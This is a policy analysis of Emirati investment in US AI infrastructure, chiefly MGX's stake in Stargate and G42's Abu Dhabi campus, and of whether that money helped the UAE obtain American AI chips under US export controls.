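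G42 categorically denied Gallagher's allegations in January 2024. It said that its work with some Chinese companies was normal for a global technology business and that its policy since 2022 had been to avoid Chinese partners in advanced technology, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). The next month, Gallagher welcomed news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The Edge Malaysia reported that G42 also reached an agreement with the US government to end cooperation with Beijing.

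Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, the deal put Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on G42's board and included a binding security framework drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei.

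The missile allegation concerns events that US agencies knew about by 2022, so it does not show that G42 broke the promises it made later. The sale of G42's Chinese holdings is harder to assess because the Senate Democrats cite a Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund, which would have kept the holdings in Abu Dhabi. The Microsoft safeguards apply to G42, and there is no public sign that they also cover MGX. The danger in a Stargate stake would have depended on its terms, since a passive investor would have had little technical information to pass on.

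### Leverage without formal control

An investor without a vote can still influence a company that expects to need the investor's money again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this problem in a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, when the company was preparing to seek money from the UAE and Qatar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes him as wanting investments that were "purely financial" and gave the investors no leverage. But Amodei conceded that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them "some soft power". He also worried that Anthropic might have to make further concessions to get the largest sums.

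Under this argument, an investor can influence a company without threatening anyone, because a company that has planned its spending around the next investment has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who might provide it. The CFIUS rules would not easily cover this influence, since they apply to rights and arrangements, and an expectation of future money may be neither.

Amodei supported accepting the money, arguing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that a company without access to it would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier of AI. Competitors were already taking Gulf money. He would have preferred the whole industry to hold back, but thought refusing alone would put Anthropic at a significant disadvantage. He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and he admitted that he was not "thrilled" by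 the compromise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. MGX later became an Anthropic shareholder.

An investor has more leverage when the company cannot easily replace it. MGX was to supply at most about 15 percent of Stargate LLC's equity, and SoftBank and OpenAI later planned projects without it. Abu Dhabi had a stronger position in OpenAI's own fundraising, because the UAE funds in talks with the company in October 2026 might have supplied up to a third of the planned round. Such leverage is greatest before the investor pays, because a shareholder cannot easily take back money the company has already spent.

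Supporters of foreign investment in Stargate emphasized that the data centers would be in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the partners said the project would "secure American leadership in AI". According to Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump’s $100 Billion AI Project Stargate Is Designed to Benefit*, they also said it would provide a strategic capability to protect the United States and its allies. A data center in Texas is subject to American law whoever owns it, and a minority shareholder in Abu Dhabi cannot ship the center's chips abroad. If American developers cannot raise enough money at home, capital from a friendly state may also let them build in the United States what they would otherwise build elsewhere or not at all.

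This argument is strongest when the foreign money pays for something that would not otherwise exist. But *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that investment from an ally can give hostile parties indirect access to strategic assets, because investors are linked through complex ownership networks. MGX's benefit to Stargate looks small, because neither the Abilene site nor SoftBank's later plans depended on its money. Investing in Texas also did not mean that Abu Dhabi would forgo its own data centers. In the week of the announcement, Xiao said at Davos that the UAE alone needed five gigawatts of computing capacity.

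## Whether Gulf investment helped the UAE obtain American AI chips

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, shortly before Xiao spoke at Davos and eight days before the Stargate announcement. The rule capped sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, including the UAE, although companies could avoid the national limits by making security commitments, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Xiao was G42's chief executive and an MGX director, so he had an interest in both sides of any trade of chips for investment.

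### From a chip cap to an agreement

In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump in Washington, and the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Emirati direct investment in the country stood at $35 billion in 2023, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), so the pledge was 40 times that amount. The UAE has not broken the pledge down by project, so it is hard to tell whether any particular investment is new.

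On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. That ended the cap, but the UAE still needed export licenses, as it had since 2023. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required them for certain groups of countries, and the UAE was in one of those groups until July 2026, when BIS published *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register. During those 14 months, American officials could withhold a license until the UAE did what they asked.

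Trump and the UAE's president unveiled an AI agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) described a five-gigawatt campus there, the capacity Xiao had asked for at Davos, from which American cloud companies would serve the region. Both governments also promised to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). Investing in America was therefore partly a benefit the UAE wanted from the agreement, as well as something it offered in exchange for chips.

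### What the UAE has to match

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The White House wording is looser, allowing the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" the American data centers. News reports instead describe a match in dollars, but they differ on which dollars are to be matched.

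The difference could be large. Suppose a data center in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion, of which G42 pays $10 billion for the buildings and an American company pays $20 billion for the chips.

| Source | What the UAE must match | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The White House and Sacks | The size and power of the data center | An equally large US data center, about $30 billion at the same cost |
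| Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) | The UAE's own spending in Abu Dhabi | $10 billion |
| NDTV | The value of the chips shipped | $20 billion |

Neither government has published rules for counting investments. If a minority stake counted for the whole data center, the UAE could meet the size test cheaply. Aligned, which MGX and its partners bought, has more than 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity across the US and Latin America, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*. That is more than the five gigawatts planned for the whole Abu Dhabi campus, although some of Aligned's capacity is outside the US.

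No public document counts MGX's Stargate commitment toward the data-center match. UAE Preferred's *MGX Joins US Partners in $500 Billion US AI Infrastructure Partnership 'Stargate'* (2025), on an investment site run by the UAE embassy, comes closest by describing the investment as supporting the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge. But MGX joined Stargate two months before the UAE made that pledge, and the pledge is broader than the match. The embassy site later described the UAE as "already funding" projects like Stargate, but it gave no amount, and there is no public evidence that MGX paid into Stargate LLC.

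Axios reported that the matching money could go to Stargate's American sites, but called these investments "new", which suggests that they would come on top of the January commitment. A September 2026 Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), reported that the UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for chips and other technology. The story did not name MGX or give a sum. By then the Stargate name covered many projects, so an Emirati investment in any of them could fit the description.

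### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, is a different project from the venture MGX joined, though the two share a name and several companies. OpenAI and G42 announced Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

| | Stargate LLC | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United States | Abu Dhabi |
| Emirati company | MGX, as an equity funder | G42, as builder |
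| Who pays | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were to supply the equity | G42 pays for the buildings |
| Who operates it | OpenAI was to have operational responsibility | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Plan | $500 billion over four years | One gigawatt, at a cost of about $30 billion |

OpenAI is the main customer. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, so G42 may own the buildings but not most of the computers inside.

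The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth going to G42. G42's share alone would equal the total under an earlier plan, which was about 100,000 a year. Nellis reported for Reuters that the first phase, due in 2026, would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. If that phase is the first 200 megawatts, the full five gigawatts would need about 2.5 million chips, or five years of the planned quota.

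The licenses came slowly. As of July 2025, the Commerce Department had no plans to approve chips for G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by IEEE ComSoc. In October it approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. The following month, it authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

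BIS loosened the conditions on 10 July 2026. UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, no longer need licenses for AI chips bound for the UAE, though other Emirati companies still do. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and BIS wrote that they would have to apply for approval if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then.

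In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE would probably spread the project's later phases across the country and was considering putting some facilities underground. They expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection against air attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

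A 17 November press release, published by IT Business Net as *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as due that year. The embassy gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, but Al Otaiba himself said 200 in May 2025. At full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

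### Whether the money bought the chips

Emirati investment in general seems to have affected the licenses. A US official told Bloomberg that the October 2025 approvals came after the UAE "made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment". Bloomberg added that the timing of later permits would depend partly on further Emirati investment. The Wall Street Journal, in a story summarized by TipRanks, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had pressed the UAE to finalize its American investments before he authorized deliveries. The reports relied on unnamed officials, and Tom's Hardware noted conflicting accounts of who or what was causing the delay. But the reports are consistent with the matching commitment the White House had published.

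The UAE might have got many of the chips without the investment. The Biden administration issued some licenses near the end of its term, after G42 had promised to cut ties with Huawei and before MGX joined Stargate. Trump officials also wanted to keep Chinese suppliers out of the Gulf. Sacks argued that the previous policy had "forced these countries into China's arms". But there was little evidence that the threat from Chinese suppliers was urgent. Huawei had offered customers in the UAE only a few thousand chips of an older model, and some officials took this as a sign that it could not supply many more.

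American companies had their own reasons to want the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump that the agreement was important. The first licenses went to American companies, and most of the planned quota was intended for them. This makes the deal look partly like industrial policy to increase sales of American chips and cloud services. But commercial demand does not explain why Lutnick would delay profitable exports until the UAE had settled its investments.

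In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the July 2026 changes differently, attributing them to the UAE's defense partnership with the United States and its support in the war against Iran. In the rule itself, BIS also cited Emirati direct investment of "over $1 trillion", including in AI. That is about 30 times the White House figure for 2023, so it probably includes money the UAE has only promised.

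The only official statement linking MGX to chips is in the rule, where BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. The law firm Steptoe points out that MGX did not get the exemption that G42 did. BIS gave no reason for favoring MGX, and the rule does not mention Stargate.

No public document ties MGX's Stargate commitment to an export license, and the timing makes it unlikely that the commitment was a condition for one. If it had been, American officials would have had reason to hold back chips as Stargate LLC stalled and SoftBank planned its projects without MGX, but they expanded the UAE's access. The commitment may have helped indirectly, by showing in Trump's first week that Abu Dhabi would pay for American data centers.

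### The World Liberty Financial allegations

Another Emirati investment complicates this account. In March 2025 MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by the Trump family's World Liberty Financial, which promises to redeem each token for one dollar. A stablecoin issuer holds buyers' money in reserve and usually keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. World Liberty's role became public on 1 May, two weeks before the chip agreement.

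The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had also agreed on 16 January 2025 to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. That was four days before Trump's inauguration and five days before the Stargate announcement.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July 2026 export rule "corrupt". Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million from the sale of the stake, and she called for Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. CNBC noted that nothing in the rule showed that Emirati dealings with World Liberty had influenced it. The report included no response from MGX, World Liberty or the White House.

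When the stake came to light, Trump said that he did not know about it and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty denied that Trump took part in the deal or that the deal had anything to do with chip policy. The White House counsel said Trump was not involved in business deals that would bear on his constitutional duties.

The order of events is suggestive but not conclusive, because the UAE was promising money for American industry in the same months. The text of an export rule is also unlikely to contain evidence of improper influence. Investigators would need the officials' communications, or testimony about why the planned quota grew fivefold.

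### Trading chips for investment

Governments can use export controls to shape AI development because advanced models need large numbers of chips that few companies can make. Under the UAE agreement, the United States also uses its control over chip exports to attract investment. Supporters and critics disagree about whether this makes the controls less effective at shaping AI development.

Sacks said in March 2026 that selling chips to the UAE had been a turning point in making American technology a "dominant standard" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that data centers in the Gulf would extend American AI capacity and help it outcompete China's across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco,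 doubted that the United States could win the AI race without partners who had capital and energy. Cisco is a partner in Stargate UAE, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

Critics reply that China could not easily have taken the Gulf market. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published the argument that China is so short of AI chips that any it sold to the UAE would reduce its own supply. On this view, the United States had time to demand stricter terms. Some Trump officials agreed, telling Bloomberg that the May agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough. In a June 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), the committee's chairman took a middle position, welcoming the deal's potential if it came with appropriate guardrails.

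Smuggling is the more familiar risk. Sacks called fears of it overblown, telling The National that AI chips sit in large, heavy computers and are not "like diamonds in a briefcase". Misuse through remote access is harder to see, since a Chinese company could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips. G42 is testing a system that would let American officials check in real time who is using its chips. US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg praised the plan but described it as voluntary. Researchers at CSIS toured a G42 data center and found nothing to contradict the company's account that its security matched normal American commercial standards. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* asks whether such standards would be enough, in either country, to protect against attacks by states.

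The number of chips matters as well as their security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that Saudi or Emirati companies would be on track to build frontier-scale data centers if they acquired more than the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips over two years. G42's planned share would be 200,000 chips over two years. That is half the threshold if the chips are H100s, but G42 would reach the threshold with newer chips if each had twice the computing power of an H100. The July 2026 exemption sets no limit on how many chips G42 may buy.

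Two Carnegie researchers, Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy, had objected to the location itself. In the Washington Post in 2025, they called putting so many of the chips in a conflict-prone region "a major unforced error," according to The National. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers eight months later made that objection much stronger, and investment in Texas does not protect a site in Abu Dhabi.

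Matching also makes the controls harder to judge. Officials can count dollars invested more easily than they can verify that nobody has misused a chip, so a deal may look successful while its security remains uncertain. Licensing individual shipments at least lets the government stop sending chips if a buyer breaks its promises. BIS has given up that check for G42 until April 2027, and much of the equipment may already be in Abu Dhabi by then.
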